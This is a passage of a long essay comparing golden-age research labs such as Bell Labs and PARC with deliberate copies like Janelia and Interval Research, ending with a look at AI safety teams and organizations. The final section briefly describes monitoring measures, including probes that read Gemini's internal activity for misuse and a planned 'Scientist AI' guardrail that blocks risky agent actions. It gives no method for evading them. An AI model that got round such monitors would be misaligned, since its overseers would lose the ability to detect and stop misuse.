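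Pay is harder to assess because most of the evidence comes from people's memories. Physics World's *What made Bell Labs special?* (2012), a review of Gertner's book by someone who had spent three summers at the lab, says that university jobs paid poorly and that scientists had few ways to get rich quickly. Bell Labs salaries were comfortable, but nobody could make a fortune there and retire on it.

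AT&T's lab did have rivals for physicists. In the early 1960s, a physicist who worked on lasers could also find a well-paid job at IBM, Hughes Aircraft, American Optical or a smaller firm called Technical Research Group. In a survey of physics journals, industrial scientists wrote 71% of the American laser papers from 1963. These physicists had few chances to start a company with investors' money. Venture capital existed in the 1950s but became important only later, with the semiconductor and biotechnology industries.

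### The new division of labour

Universities, start-ups and large companies have since divided the work between them. Arora and colleagues trace this partly to federal research money and partly to the Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 law that let universities own and license inventions from publicly funded research. Universities did 24% of American research in 1985 and 34% in 2015. Large companies found that they could buy inventions from outside, and many cut their own science. General Electric's corporate lab had 1,649 staff with doctorates in 1979 and 475 in 1998. Fortune 500 companies won 41% of the R&D 100 awards, a yearly prize for new technology, in 1971 and 6% in 2006.

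Arora and colleagues do not think the new arrangement has fully replaced the old labs. University researchers tend to follow their curiosity and publish insights that need a lot of work before anyone can use them, and start-ups rarely have enough specialists to do that work on a large project. This supports admirers of the old labs who say something valuable disappeared. But the economists also doubt that big corporate labs will become as important as they once were. Long-term research survives in a company only if managers protect it from the business divisions' demand for quick results, and a lab with that protection can lose touch with the business, as PARC did.

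The new arrangement also changed the market for researchers. Ilan Gur argues from this change that so many groups now compete for talent that no single lab can dominate. According to the summary on Noahpinion, he cites Moderna and BioNTech, which developed mRNA vaccines as start-ups, as examples of a better way to do fundamental work.

Gur is probably right about dominance, but Bell Labs never had more than a small part of the country's talent. In 1975 it employed 481 physicists with doctorates, which Physics Today put at 2.5% of the American total. Its share was surely higher in the few fields most important to it, and higher still among the best people in those fields. A new lab with a few dozen excellent researchers in one narrow field could come closer to that concentration than Gur's argument suggests. But the new lab would have more trouble keeping them for 30 years, because any of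 them could leave to start a company.

Noah Smith objects that start-ups depend on market sentiment. When technology shares fell sharply, investors cut back on start-ups, especially expensive ones. A company whose research takes ten years may go through two or three such falls, whereas AT&T's customers kept paying their telephone bills in bad years.

### A billion dollars before the first product

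Some investors now fund research on a scale similar to AT&T's. Jeff Dean, one of Google's leading engineers since its early years, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which builds AI agents that propose experiments, run them and learn from the results. On December 2 Dean announced a first funding round of $1.2 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). The company then had 43 staff, so it had raised about $28 million per employee. In March AMI Labs, a start-up founded by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, had raised $1.03 billion when it was four months old.

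On the hopeful view, these rounds show that patient research money no longer depends on a monopoly or a Cold War. A founder gets the money before there is anything to sell, and no executive can take it back at a budget meeting, as Xerox's executives could. The sums are large even by the standards of people who want to revive corporate research. In a plan published by the Federation of American Scientists, Tsao proposes about ten labs that would each spend $120 million a year. Discovery Loop's first round would fund one of them for ten years.

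Whether the money can support long-term research depends on how fast a company spends it. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing, $1.2 billion will support 60 researchers for 20 years or 500 researchers for less than two and a half. Investors usually want the faster-spending company. In August Discovery Loop was reportedly discussing a valuation of around $10 billion, and investors who buy at that price need the company's value to rise well above it.

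The other worry is that the money mainly raises researchers' pay. Suppose 1,000 people can do a certain kind of research, and employers together spend $1 billion a year on their pay. If investors add another billion a year, average pay doubles to $2 million, but there are still 1,000 researchers. A foundation with $50 million a year could have hired 50 of them before and can now hire 25. Dean's co-founders all came from Google, so in the short run the new lab gained researchers that Google lost.

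This is too gloomy as a forecast for a decade or more. High pay draws students into a field, and ARPA's grants produced a generation of computer scientists within about eight years. Much of the new money also buys computing power, and a company can order more of that. Discovery Loop's plan, if it works, would weaken the objection further, because AI agents would do much of the work that labs now hire people to do.

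Both views can be right, for different founders. Someone with Dean's record, in a field that investors expect to be very profitable, can now raise as much as AT&T once took from telephone customers. A less famous founder, or one whose results won't be sold, has to pay the higher salaries without the higher funding. Arora and Belenzon cite research showing that venture capital goes mostly to software, digital products and biotechnology and neglects areas such as materials and clean energy. Discovery Loop is four months old and AMI Labs about a year old, so it is too early to know how patient their investors will be when an expensive line of research fails.

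| Condition | Role then | Substitute now | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense research contracts | Over half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s; 7.5% of Bell Labs' income in 1975 | Changed source: companies now fund about three-quarters of American research and development | Strong for IBM; weak as an explanation of Bell Labs' basic research |
| Government as a guaranteed buyer | Took 36% to 48% of American semiconductors from 1955 to 1960 | Mostly gone: the share of noncompetitive production contracts has halved since 1980 | Strong on the purchases, moderate on their effect on labs |
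| Researchers trained at someone else's expense | ARPA trained many of the people PARC hired | Changed source: universities, and large AI companies such as Google | Strong for PARC; weak that funding cuts drove people there |
| Weak universities | Gave companies a reason to do their own science before 1940 | Gone in most fields; the cost of computing has a similar effect in AI | Good: 466 companies, but no proof of cause |
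| Few ways for a scientist to get rich | Helped Bell Labs hire people and keep them | Gone: investors will pay good researchers to leave | Plausible, but mostly recollection |
| Patient research money | Came from telephone customers at AT&T and copier profits at Xerox | Changed source for a few AI founders; scarce for most others | Strong that the money exists; too early to judge its patience |

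## Labs built on purpose to copy Bell Labs or PARC

Several founders have tried to build a new Bell Labs or PARC without telephone customers or copier patents to pay for it. Their labs are the most direct test of whether the structure works without the old conditions. A lab counts as a deliberate copy only if its founders named a golden-age lab as their model, because people tend to notice a resemblance to Bell Labs once a lab has succeeded.

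Here, a copy counts as a success if within ten years of opening it produces at least one result that changes how people outside the lab work. Papers, patents and spin-off companies don't count by themselves. The ten-year limit is roughly what Jack Goldman, the chief scientist who proposed PARC to Xerox in 1969, asked for. He told executives to expect nothing of business value in five years but something in ten, according to *A History of Silicon Valley*.

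The test favors large labs, because a lab with 600 staff has many more chances to pass than a lab with 50. Passing also doesn't show that the funder spent its money well. And the test can miss slow work, such as Bell Labs' cellular network, which would have failed because it took about 30 years to get from sketches to testing.

### Janelia Research Campus

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American nonprofit, pays scientists to do biomedical research at universities. In 1999 its incoming president, Thomas Cech, and the geneticist Gerald Rubin began discussing what else it might do. HHMI considered adding 60 university researchers to the 300 it already supported, but decided instead to build Janelia, a laboratory on the Potomac about 30 miles from Washington. Physics Today's *New Hughes Center a Biological Reflection of the Old Bell Labs* (2004) put HHMI's commitment at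 about $500 million and the cost of the main building at $320 million. Janelia opened in 2006.

Rubin's team studied the best years of Bell Labs and of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. According to Janelia Research Campus's own history, the principles they adopted were small groups, leaders who still do experiments themselves, internal funding, good support facilities, limited tenure, and a high value on originality and collegiality. The Cambridge lab is evidence against the view that a great lab needs a monopoly, since British taxpayers funded it and its scientists won about a dozen Nobel Prizes. Because Janelia drew on both labs, its achievements can't be credited to the Bell Labs model alone.

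Janelia's planners settled its structure before they knew what the lab would study. They picked brain circuits and imaging only after a series of workshops in 2004, when construction had already begun. Most founders start with a subject and choose a structure to suit it, so Janelia is an unusually clean test of whether the structure itself can be copied.

The original plan called for 24 groups of no more than six people. Scientists would get a six-year term with no duty to publish, no outside grants and no tenure. They would then either get five more years or leave within the next two years, taking some HHMI money with them. Rubin wanted people to stay for 10 or 15 years but not 30, whereas most people at Bell Labs stayed for their whole careers.

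Rubin also wanted applicants to propose ideas with about a 20% chance of success, and said that if an idea had a 90% chance, he would send the applicant away to think of something bolder. That is a sensible rule for a lab of Janelia's size. If 24 groups each try one such idea, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, about five will work, and the chance that none does is about one in 200. With only three groups, the chance that none works would be about one in two.

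*Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, published in 2019 by Rubin and Erin O'Shea, reviews the first 12 years. Rubin was then Janelia's director and O'Shea was HHMI's president, so neither was a neutral judge, but they were fairly open about what had gone wrong. Among the successes they reported was that good scientists would come without tenure, and that some gave up tenure elsewhere to do so. They also found that putting instrument builders next to the people who needed their instruments sped up the work. Their best evidence is how many other labs used Janelia's tools. Staff had sent more than 5,600 samples of fluorescent dye to over 900 laboratories, and companies were selling, or preparing to sell, four of its microscopes.

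Janelia passes the ten-year test on its GCaMP sensors alone. These are proteins that glow when a nerve cell is active, and neuroscientists all over the world use them. Janelia's researchers published an especially popular version in 2013, seven years after the campus opened, and by 2019 their three main papers on the sensors had more than 3,600 citations.

Two of Janelia's better-known achievements are weaker evidence. Eric Betzig won a Nobel Prize in 2014 for a microscope technique he published the year Janelia opened, after he and a colleague had built the instrument in the colleague's living room. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Janelia is famous for its work on fruit flies. That work led to a map of all 54.5 million connections in the fly's brain, but not until 2024, eight years too late for the test.

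Janelia's small groups were good at inventing tools but often couldn't make them reliable enough for thousands of strangers to use. Janelia therefore set up project teams, staffed mostly by scientists without their own labs and run by separate managers, to turn working demonstrations into finished products. Rubin and O'Shea credit these teams with a disproportionate share of Janelia's influence. The planners had in effect copied only the research arm of Bell Labs, and then found that they needed development too. Other labs made up only of researchers could have the same problem.

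Rubin and O'Shea also noticed a slow drift toward ordinary academic life. Unless managers pushed back, people protected successful programs, built up their own reputations and took fewer risks together. Managers generally couldn't change how someone liked to work after hiring them. The remedy was to close each research area after 15 years, however well it was doing.

Janelia's managers abandoned that remedy within seven years. They had started a 15-year program in 2019 on how brains produce thought and another in 2022 on cell physiology. In 2026 they decided to close both and concentrate on a small transparent fish whose whole brain is visible while it swims. Six to eight labs that work on rodents have about three years to leave, each with $1 million in transition money, according to The Transmitter's *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*. Rubin called the scientists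 first-rate but said that their work didn't depend on Janelia. One group leader told The Transmitter that "all promises of long-term stability have been broken."

Rubin has a point, because he said in 2004 that he wanted Janelia to make discoveries nobody would have made without it. But Janelia bars its scientists from outside grants and doesn't expect frequent papers, so those who have to leave early will have few grants or papers to show when they apply for university jobs. Future recruits will know this when Janelia offers them freedom from short-term pressure.

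HHMI funds Janelia from its endowment, not directly from a monopoly's profits. That endowment came largely from the 1985 sale of Hughes Aircraft, a big military contractor, to General Motors for about $5 billion. A critic could fairly say that Cold War military spending indirectly paid for Janelia 20 years later. Still, a rich donor can provide an endowment at any time, which makes this kind of funding easier to copy than Cold War spending.

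It is harder to say whether Janelia was a better use of the money than funding 60 more university researchers. In 2019, Rubin and O'Shea expected that the importance of Janelia's tools would take another decade to become clear, and that comparing its work with university work would be difficult even then.

### Interval Research

In the early 1990s Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen telephoned David Liddle, who had led development of the Xerox Star. As Liddle recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Liddle* (2020), Allen wanted a lab like PARC, except that it would start companies to sell its inventions and would not have to rely on one big company. In March 1992 they announced Interval Research, based in Palo Alto like PARC. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Vets Form Futuristic PC Venture* (1992) reported that it would have about 100 employees and funding for at least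 ten years.

Allen's idea addressed PARC's most famous weakness, which Liddle knew well. He left Xerox in 1982, after executives merged the Star's sales force into a larger one and refused to go further into computing. Xerox was built to sell large, expensive machines, and by Liddle's account it cost the company a couple of thousand dollars just to enter an order. He now thinks the executives were probably right, though, because they were fighting IBM, Kodak and the Japanese for the copier business, and another $50 million or $100 million in computer sales wouldn't have saved them. Liddle had good reason to be bitter, but his account is kinder to Xerox than the usual one.

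Interval was very secretive, and outsiders mainly saw its spin-offs. Purple Moon, which made computer games for girls, shut down before the toy maker Mattel bought it. Carnelian, a web-publishing company, also closed. Tech Monitor reported in 1999 that Electric Planet, which worked on computer vision, had received a $6 million investment from Intel and Interval, and that the toy company Zowie had merged into an education business. Tech Monitor's list of spin-offs doesn't include Ogopogo Studios, a video-game company that Interval launched alongside Purple Moon. Ogopogo may have closed or changed its name.

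By 1999 Allen was pressing the lab for "less R and more D." He had also been buying cable companies. The four that Tech Monitor lists among his recent purchases cost him $14 billion, about 140 times the usual estimate of what he spent on Interval. The lab turned toward cable and interactive television, and Liddle gave up running it. Allen closed it in April 2000, two years short of the ten he had promised. Markoff (2000) reported in *A Silicon Valley Laboratory Shuts Down* that 30 of the last 50 employees would get offers from a new broadband group, and wrote that the effort had "ended in failure." Salon's *Money for nothing* put the cost at $100 million and found nothing "memorable or durable" to show for it.

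Interval left about 130 American patents, according to Digital Trends, though Datamation reports that Allen's licensing company claimed some 300. In 2010 the company sued Apple, Google, Facebook and eight others over methods such as recommending content related to what a customer is looking at. Interval would pass the ten-year test if the industry got these ideas from the lab, but the company didn't have to prove that to win. A patent owner has to show only that a product uses the invention, not that the product's engineers learned it from the inventor. The suit also went badly. Justia's *Interval Licensing, LLC v. AOL, Inc* (2018) covers a patent on showing content in unused parts of a screen. A federal appeals court upheld rulings that several of the patent's claims were too vague, in 2014, and that four more were too abstract to patent, in 2018.

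Liddle says that Interval sold some companies and licensed some technology but didn't earn back what it spent, "as is always the case with research." PARC is an exception, since its inventions earned Xerox billions. Interval also employed people who later did influential work elsewhere, including Caterina Fake, a co-founder of Flickr, and the graphics researcher Paul Debevec. The lab could be given some credit for that, but so could any employer that hires well.

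Interval therefore counts as a failure, but that judgment is uncertain because few insiders have described what went on there. Techdirt's *The Story Behind Interval* attributes their silence partly to "gag orders" in their severance agreements, which are one more reason historians have so little evidence about failed copies.

### Why Janelia did better

The two labs seem to have spent similar amounts per employee in real terms. If Salon's figure is right, Interval cost $12.5 million a year, or about $125,000 in 1990s money for each of its roughly 100 employees. Janelia has about 600 staff and a yearly budget of $130 million, according to an undated flyer from Janelia Research Campus, or about $217,000 each. Inflation accounts for most or all of the difference. Janelia's financial advantage was that it could employ several times as many people and keep paying them for 20 years.

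Janelia also had a much easier time getting its results used. Biologists elsewhere already wanted tools like its microscopes and dyes, and its inventors could test them first with biologists on its own staff. Janelia didn't need to make a profit on them either. Interval had to find buyers for products that nobody had asked for, through start-ups that had to raise their own money. Reinhardt's explanation of why Xerox succeeded with laser printers but not computers applies here too. Allen freed his researchers from the kind of company that had wasted PARC's computers, but this also left them without a company that could sell their products, as Xerox had sold PARC's printers.

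Neither funder was as patient as it had promised to be. Allen stopped after eight of the ten years, and HHMI is closing 15-year programs that it started seven and four years ago. But HHMI is keeping the lab, and because it exists to support biomedical research, it is unlikely to turn to an unrelated business, as Allen did with cable television. Neither lab could have done much about a broken promise, because each depended on a single funder and had no contract with anyone else. AT&T's operating companies, by contrast, owed their fee every year under a long-standing contract. The lesson for a founder is to get as much of the money as possible in advance, or at least in a form that is hard to take back.

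Timing probably hurt Interval as well. *A History of Silicon Valley* attributes PARC's success partly to a shortage of start-up opportunities, which left computer scientists in 1970 with few tempting alternatives. Interval worked in the same town during the internet boom of the 1990s, when a researcher with a good idea could easily find investors and thousands of people were trying to guess the future of computing. Critics who stress the old labour market could cite Interval as a good example. But the two labs worked in different fields and differed in too many other ways for anyone to say how much each factor mattered.

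### Alan Kay's attempts and other cases

Alan Kay, who led the work on the Alto's overlapping windows, has tried to recreate PARC inside several companies. In 2013 he began planning a lab "in the spirit of Xerox PARC" with Vishal Sikka, the chief technology officer of the German software company SAP, according to *At Dynamicland, The Building Is The Computer*. The lab, called the Communications Design Group, opened in San Francisco and Los Angeles in February 2014. Dynamicland's *CDG* reports that the group's members moved in May 2016 to a new nonprofit called HARC, the Human Advancement Research Community. HARC was part of the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *HARC*, Altman (2016) traced it to a conversation with Kay about inventing future computing technologies.

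This did not last either. A former member of the SAP group writes in *Sketches from CDG* that the funding ran out before one of its projects had made much progress. In 2018 some of the researchers, led by Bret Victor, founded Dynamicland, a nonprofit in Oakland where people compute by moving real objects around a room. It describes itself as a group in the spirit of PARC and Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse. By June 2020 Y Combinator had cut ties with the whole research arm, according to an update to *YC Research* (Altman, 2015).

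The SAP group, HARC and Dynamicland involved many of the same people, so they are not three separate failures. The first two are one case, which failed, and Dynamicland has until 2028. The failure is stronger evidence about funders than about the structure, because no funder gave the researchers anything like ten years.

Kay thinks companies are bad places for such labs. In *5 Steps To Re-create Xerox PARC's Design Magic*, he says that either nobody in the company really wants the lab or the managers "want to monetize everything." Kay (2017) adds in *Some excerpts from recent Alan Kay emails* that researchers from PARC and its ARPA-funded forerunners went on to Apple, Microsoft, DEC, IBM and elsewhere with the same talents and more experience, but never matched their earlier work. He says they had fewer resources in the early days, but the funding came on better terms and lasted longer.

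This supports the critics unusually well, because the people stayed the same while the conditions changed. But there are other explanations. People chosen for having done something extraordinary will probably do less well the next time, wherever they work. Personal computing also had more big questions left to answer in 1970 than in 1990. Kay's account may also be biased, because he is explaining his own record.

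Kay's argument also has at least one likely exception. Robert Taylor left PARC after a power struggle and in 1984 took a group of its computer scientists to a new lab at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker with many competitors. They built an early workstation with several processors and designed Modula-3, a programming language that influenced Java. The lab survived one takeover and lasted until 2002. It is unclear whether Taylor ever called it a copy of PARC.

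Microsoft Research is a more doubtful case of copying. Bill Gates approved it in 1991 on the basis of a 21-page plan by Nathan Myhrvold, and it grew to more than 1,000 scientists and engineers, according to Xconomy's *The Memo That Spawned Microsoft Research*. In a 1997 memo quoted in Xconomy's *Expansion of Microsoft Research* (2014), Myhrvold praised PARC as the most famous exception to a general neglect of research on software for ordinary users, but this doesn't show that the lab was modeled on PARC in 1991. Microsoft Research would easily pass the ten-year test, but Microsoft had a near-monopoly in personal-computer operating systems, so the lab's success couldn't show that the structure works without one.

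RCA's laboratory in Princeton, which opened in 1942, is better treated as a golden-age lab than as a copy of one. Mark Raizen's plan for a new Bell Labs, published in Physics Today in 2018, includes a clever way to raise money, which is to sell rare isotopes for medicine. But the lab's fellows would keep their university jobs and have to spend only eight weeks a year there, so the plan gives up most of the daily contact between disciplines that Mervin Kelly worked hard to arrange at Murray Hill.

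| Lab | Model | Funder | Years | Passed the ten-year test? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia | Bell Labs and the Cambridge lab | HHMI | 2006– | Yes: sensors, dyes and microscopes | High |
| Interval Research | PARC | Paul Allen | 1992–2000 | No | Fairly high, despite the secrecy |
| SAP group, then HARC | PARC | SAP, then Y Combinator's research arm | 2014 to about 2018 | No | Moderate; it had only about four years |
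| Dynamicland | PARC and Engelbart's group | Nonprofit | 2018– | Open until 2028 | None yet |
| Raizen's lab | Bell Labs | Donations and isotope sales | Proposed in 2018 | Not scored | None yet |
| Episteme | Bell Labs and PARC | Sam Altman and others | New | Too early | None yet |
| DEC's research center | Probably PARC | DEC | 1984–2002 | Probably yes | Low; may not meet the rule |
| Microsoft Research | PARC, but only in hindsight | Microsoft | 1991– | Yes | High on the result; probably doesn't meet the rule |

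One clear success and two failures are too few to give a success rate. The biggest gap in the table is the many central labs that Riordan says American companies modeled on Bell Labs in the 1950s and 1960s. A fair score would require their names, their founders' stated aims and a record of what they produced. Until someone compiles that information, the table mostly covers copies whose founders were already famous or rich.

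The table is evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that the structure achieves nothing without the old conditions. Janelia had no monopoly and no military contracts, and its scientists could have worked at many good universities. But it had a very rich parent with steady income, which suggests dependable money was the part of AT&T's situation that mattered most to the research itself.

### Keeping the structure and replacing the monopoly

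Some newer designs copy only part of a golden-age lab and look for a substitute for the rest. A focused research organization is a nonprofit start-up in which a full-time team spends a few years building one tool or data set that is too large for a university lab and too unprofitable for a company. *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in July 2026, reports early results that include the largest map yet of which drugs act on which targets in the body and a 27-fold cut in the cost of studying proteins on a large scale. The Federation promotes the idea, and a list of its best results has the same survivorship bias as a list of Bell Labs' best inventions. The cost reduction would pass the ten-year test if enough other labs adopted the method.

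Focused research organizations keep the mixed teams of the old labs but give up the long horizons and most of the freedom. They resemble Janelia's project teams without the rest of Janelia, so they should be good at finishing projects, which Janelia's small groups struggled to do. But Janelia's project teams usually started from something a small group had already shown could work. A focused research organization has to get that starting point from basic research done elsewhere, so it can't replace a lab like Bell Labs, though it can complement one.

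Tsao's plan, "Bell Labs X", would instead keep the corporate parent. About ten companies would each host a lab with a budget of $120 million a year. The host would pay $20 million and supply hard practical problems, while government agencies or philanthropies would pay the other $100 million. Ten such labs would cost $12 billion over ten years. The money would go to each lab as a whole, and the lab's leaders would choose its field and hire its staff.

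The subsidy substitutes for one advantage of monopoly. A company that would gain only $10 million from a discovery costing $30 million has reason to pursue it if others pay five-sixths of the cost, leaving the company to pay $5 million. The subsidy does less to meet Reinhardt's other condition, that the parent company must urgently need the results. A company might enjoy having a prestigious lab for a sixth of the cost and still not use its inventions.

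After about ten years the funders would compare the labs and renew only the best seven or eight, judging them on their contributions to public science and ignoring what they had done for their hosts' products. Funders could then learn from the labs that failed, which they couldn't do with a single lab, but they would learn slowly. Suppose five of the ten labs are good, with a 40% chance of a breakthrough in ten years, and five are weak, with a 20% chance. On average three labs will have a breakthrough and seven won't, and three of those seven will be good labs. If the funders dropped three of the seven at random, about 43% of the labs they dropped would be good ones, compared with 50% if they drew lots among all ten. Funders would have other evidence besides breakthroughs, so they could probably do better than this, but one round wouldn't be enough to settle which structure is best.

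The renewal rule might also weaken the labs' ties to their host companies. If a lab's survival depends only on public science, its leaders have little reason to work on the company's problems, which are the reason for putting the lab in a company.

X-Labs, a program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), is the only one of these designs with large public funding so far. In May 2026 NSF announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. The first two topics are new scientific instruments and parts for quantum computers and networks. A team can get up to $1.5 million to prepare and then up to $50 million a year, according to NSF's call for proposals. Spread evenly over the ten years, the full $1.5 billion would support only three labs at the top rate.

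X-Labs teams get paid as they reach agreed milestones, and NSF wants them to produce technology that private investors will take over. Bell Labs at its best let researchers change direction. Its managers allowed Bardeen and Brattain to put the amplifier aside and study surface electrons, which a team that had promised an amplifier by a certain date might have hesitated to do. Much will depend on how willing NSF is to rewrite a milestone when researchers find something better to work on.

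The program already has critics. The Federation reports that Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist, doubts that government money is the right way to expand independent labs. Others worry about political control of the grants or that X-Labs will take money from universities. The Federation says it won't, because the money comes from the budget of NSF's technology directorate and amounts to about 2% of the agency's research spending. R&D World points out that NSF announced the program while facing a proposed budget cut of more than half. Congress sets that budget every year, so a ten-year promise from NSF may be no safer than the one Allen made to Interval.

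NSF is still recruiting for X-Labs. CU Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* gives February 8 as the deadline for written proposals in a later round, so the ten-year test of X-Labs can't be complete until the second half of the 2030s.

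## Which of the old conditions AI safety organizations have

AI safety researchers have wondered why so few people copied Bell Labs. Many of them write on the forum LessWrong, where *What's the best explanation of intellectual generativity* collects ideas about what makes a group inventive. One answer starts from a list by John Pierce, who helped run research at Bell Labs and in 1997 tried to identify which parts of its formula were timeless. Pierce named managers who understood the technology, all the way to the top, and researchers who never had to raise money. The lab could also support a topic for years, or drop one without damaging the person who had worked on it. The respondent concludes that people are inventive by nature until financial and social pressure stops them.

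In the replies, one reader asked why Bell Labs hadn't taken over the research world, either by growing or through imitators. The same reader pointed out that Microsoft Research also had monopoly profits, the obvious explanation, and that China probably had the patience and the desire to build such a lab. Another reader thought that it is very hard for institutions to keep doing something unusual, and that an outside event can stop even those that manage it. The example was the American War on Cancer, which brought researchers more money but required them to explain in advance how their work would help with cancer.

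These were guesses, and Pierce was explaining the success of a lab where he had worked for years. But most of his list concerns how funders and managers behave, which is easier to check in an existing organization than culture is. Safety organizations are mainly teams inside AI companies, independent organizations (usually nonprofits), and government institutes. Five things matter in comparing them with Bell Labs: who pays and for how long, how close the researchers are to real problems, whether anyone can use the results, how easily the organization attracts good people, and how much time it has.

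### Google DeepMind's safety team

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on existential risks from AI, has funding most like that of the golden-age labs. Its parent company, Alphabet, had operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and about half its revenue came from search, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so part of that income is presumably monopoly rent. If the team had 50 people who cost $1 million a year each, less than three hours of Alphabet's operating income would cover the team's annual budget.

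The money still isn't safe, because Alphabet's executives can cut the team whenever they like, as Xerox's could have cut PARC, and they have expensive competing plans. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that capital spending in the same quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from operations. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. It is raising this money to keep up with its rivals, and it has many other uses for the computing power that safety researchers want.

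The team is also small, with between 30 and 50 people in 2024, depending on who counted as a member. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis put the whole organization at about 5,000 people in an interview (The Singju Post, *Demis Hassabis on AI creativity and a golden age of science*). That makes the team about 1% of DeepMind, or 2% if it has since doubled. Other people at Google also work on safety, but the research arm of Bell Labs was a larger share of its organization, at about 6% of the staff.

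The team is as close to real problems as Bell Labs was. It has Google's newest models, knows how Google made them, and has enough computing power for experiments that outsiders would struggle to run, as Google DeepMind tells applicants in a 2026 hiring post. The engineers who build and run Gemini, Google's family of AI models, are its counterpart to Western Electric. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that the team helped add probes to Gemini, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in this case for signs of misuse. Adding them meant changing many parts of Google's systems. They think it helped that Google had a written policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which led the company to start on such measures well before it needed them.

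The team also seems to meet Pierce's condition that a topic can be dropped without disgracing anyone. In 2024 its interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, worked mainly on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. When they tried the method on practical tasks, the results were mostly negative. They published those results and moved most of their effort elsewhere. Neel Nanda, who led the work, still leads the group.

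The product race has changed what DeepMind's safety team works on. Hassabis has described returning DeepMind to a "startup or entrepreneurial" way of working, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). The safety team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Part of the team now picks projects that should also matter for later systems and works with the Gemini teams to get them into the product. Shah and Farquhar give research reasons for this, arguing that today's models are probably similar to the ones that will speed up AI research, and that near-future versions of Gemini may be those models if progress is fast.

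Those are good reasons, but business managers would have wanted the same change, as Lucent's managers did at Bell Labs in the 1990s. DeepMind's team hasn't gone as far. It still studies how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, and some members still prove theorems about agents.

A deeper difference from Bell Labs is that a safety team's most important finding might be one its parent company doesn't want. AT&T could use a better amplifier as soon as the lab produced one, but its executives shelved Hickman's telephone recorder because they feared it would reduce calls. A safety team that found strong evidence that the next model was too dangerous to release would be in Hickman's position, with much more money at stake. Google DeepMind tells applicants that its safety team has significant support from the company's leaders and prefers producing knowledge to advocacy.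 That probably helps the team get its results into Gemini, but nobody knows how strong the support is until acting on a finding would cost the company a lot of money.

DeepMind can offer recruits frontier models, experienced colleagues and high pay, but several of its AI leaders had left by June 2026. That month, Hassabis said in Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026) that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab. The safety team also advises outside researchers. Google DeepMind reports that some of these researchers have since joined it and that many others work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, so the advising also helps Google's rivals recruit.

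### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, to use over that period. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products." That month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never delivered the 20% and repeatedly turned down requests for more chips.

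The team lasted ten of its planned 48 months. Paul Allen was more patient with Interval Research, which he closed after eight of its promised ten years.

Even as written, the promise was weaker than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the company's supply doubled every year, that amount would be 1.25% of the supply after four years. The team had no chips of its own, and OpenAI published no schedule for providing them. Nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the promise or had a right to complain if it didn't. By contrast, Pacific Telephone paid its fee to AT&T under a contract that regulators could inspect.

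Lack of protection may be only part of the explanation. In November 2023 Sutskever had joined other directors in firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days, and the team might have kept more influence without that dispute. But a pledge is unreliable if it depends on its sponsor winning every dispute inside the company. A safety team that wants a dependable share of computing power would do better to get a fixed allocation under its own control, with regular public reports of how much it has used.

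### Conjecture, LawZero and Resolution

Conjecture, a London start-up, tried to use investors' money to give researchers time. At its launch, Conjecture (2022) said it would do conceptual and applied research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and host independent researchers. It chose to be a for-profit company with products so that it could grow quickly and guarantee people several years to develop their ideas. The founders kept complete control. Its structure resembled a small Bell Labs, though the launch announcement doesn't mention Bell Labs.

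Conjecture began with three founders and five employees, by its own account. In November 2022 the founders published a review of its first eight months (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022, *Conjecture*). One commenter praised them for distinguishing between shipping things they liked and making progress on alignment. The same month one of the company's backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt along with his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By December 2024 Conjecture was presenting a plan for what it calls "Cognitive Software." *Conjecture*, a page on the jobs site Rocketlist, lists 18 employees and $25 million raised, though such listings are often out of date.

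If those figures are about right, Conjecture has survived but hasn't scaled alignment research the way it set out to. AT&T's researchers could leave commercial products to the telephone company, but Conjecture, like Interval, needed products that people would buy, and good alignment research doesn't automatically produce them.

In 2025, by contrast, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, founded a nonprofit called LawZero. Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero* that its purpose is to put safety ahead of commercial demands. The Guardian reported at the launch that it had roughly $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. LawZero plans to build a "Scientist AI", a system that has no goals of its own and only estimates how likely a statement is to be true. One use would be as a guardrail that blocks an action by another company's AI agent if the Scientist AI estimates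 that the chance of harm is too high.

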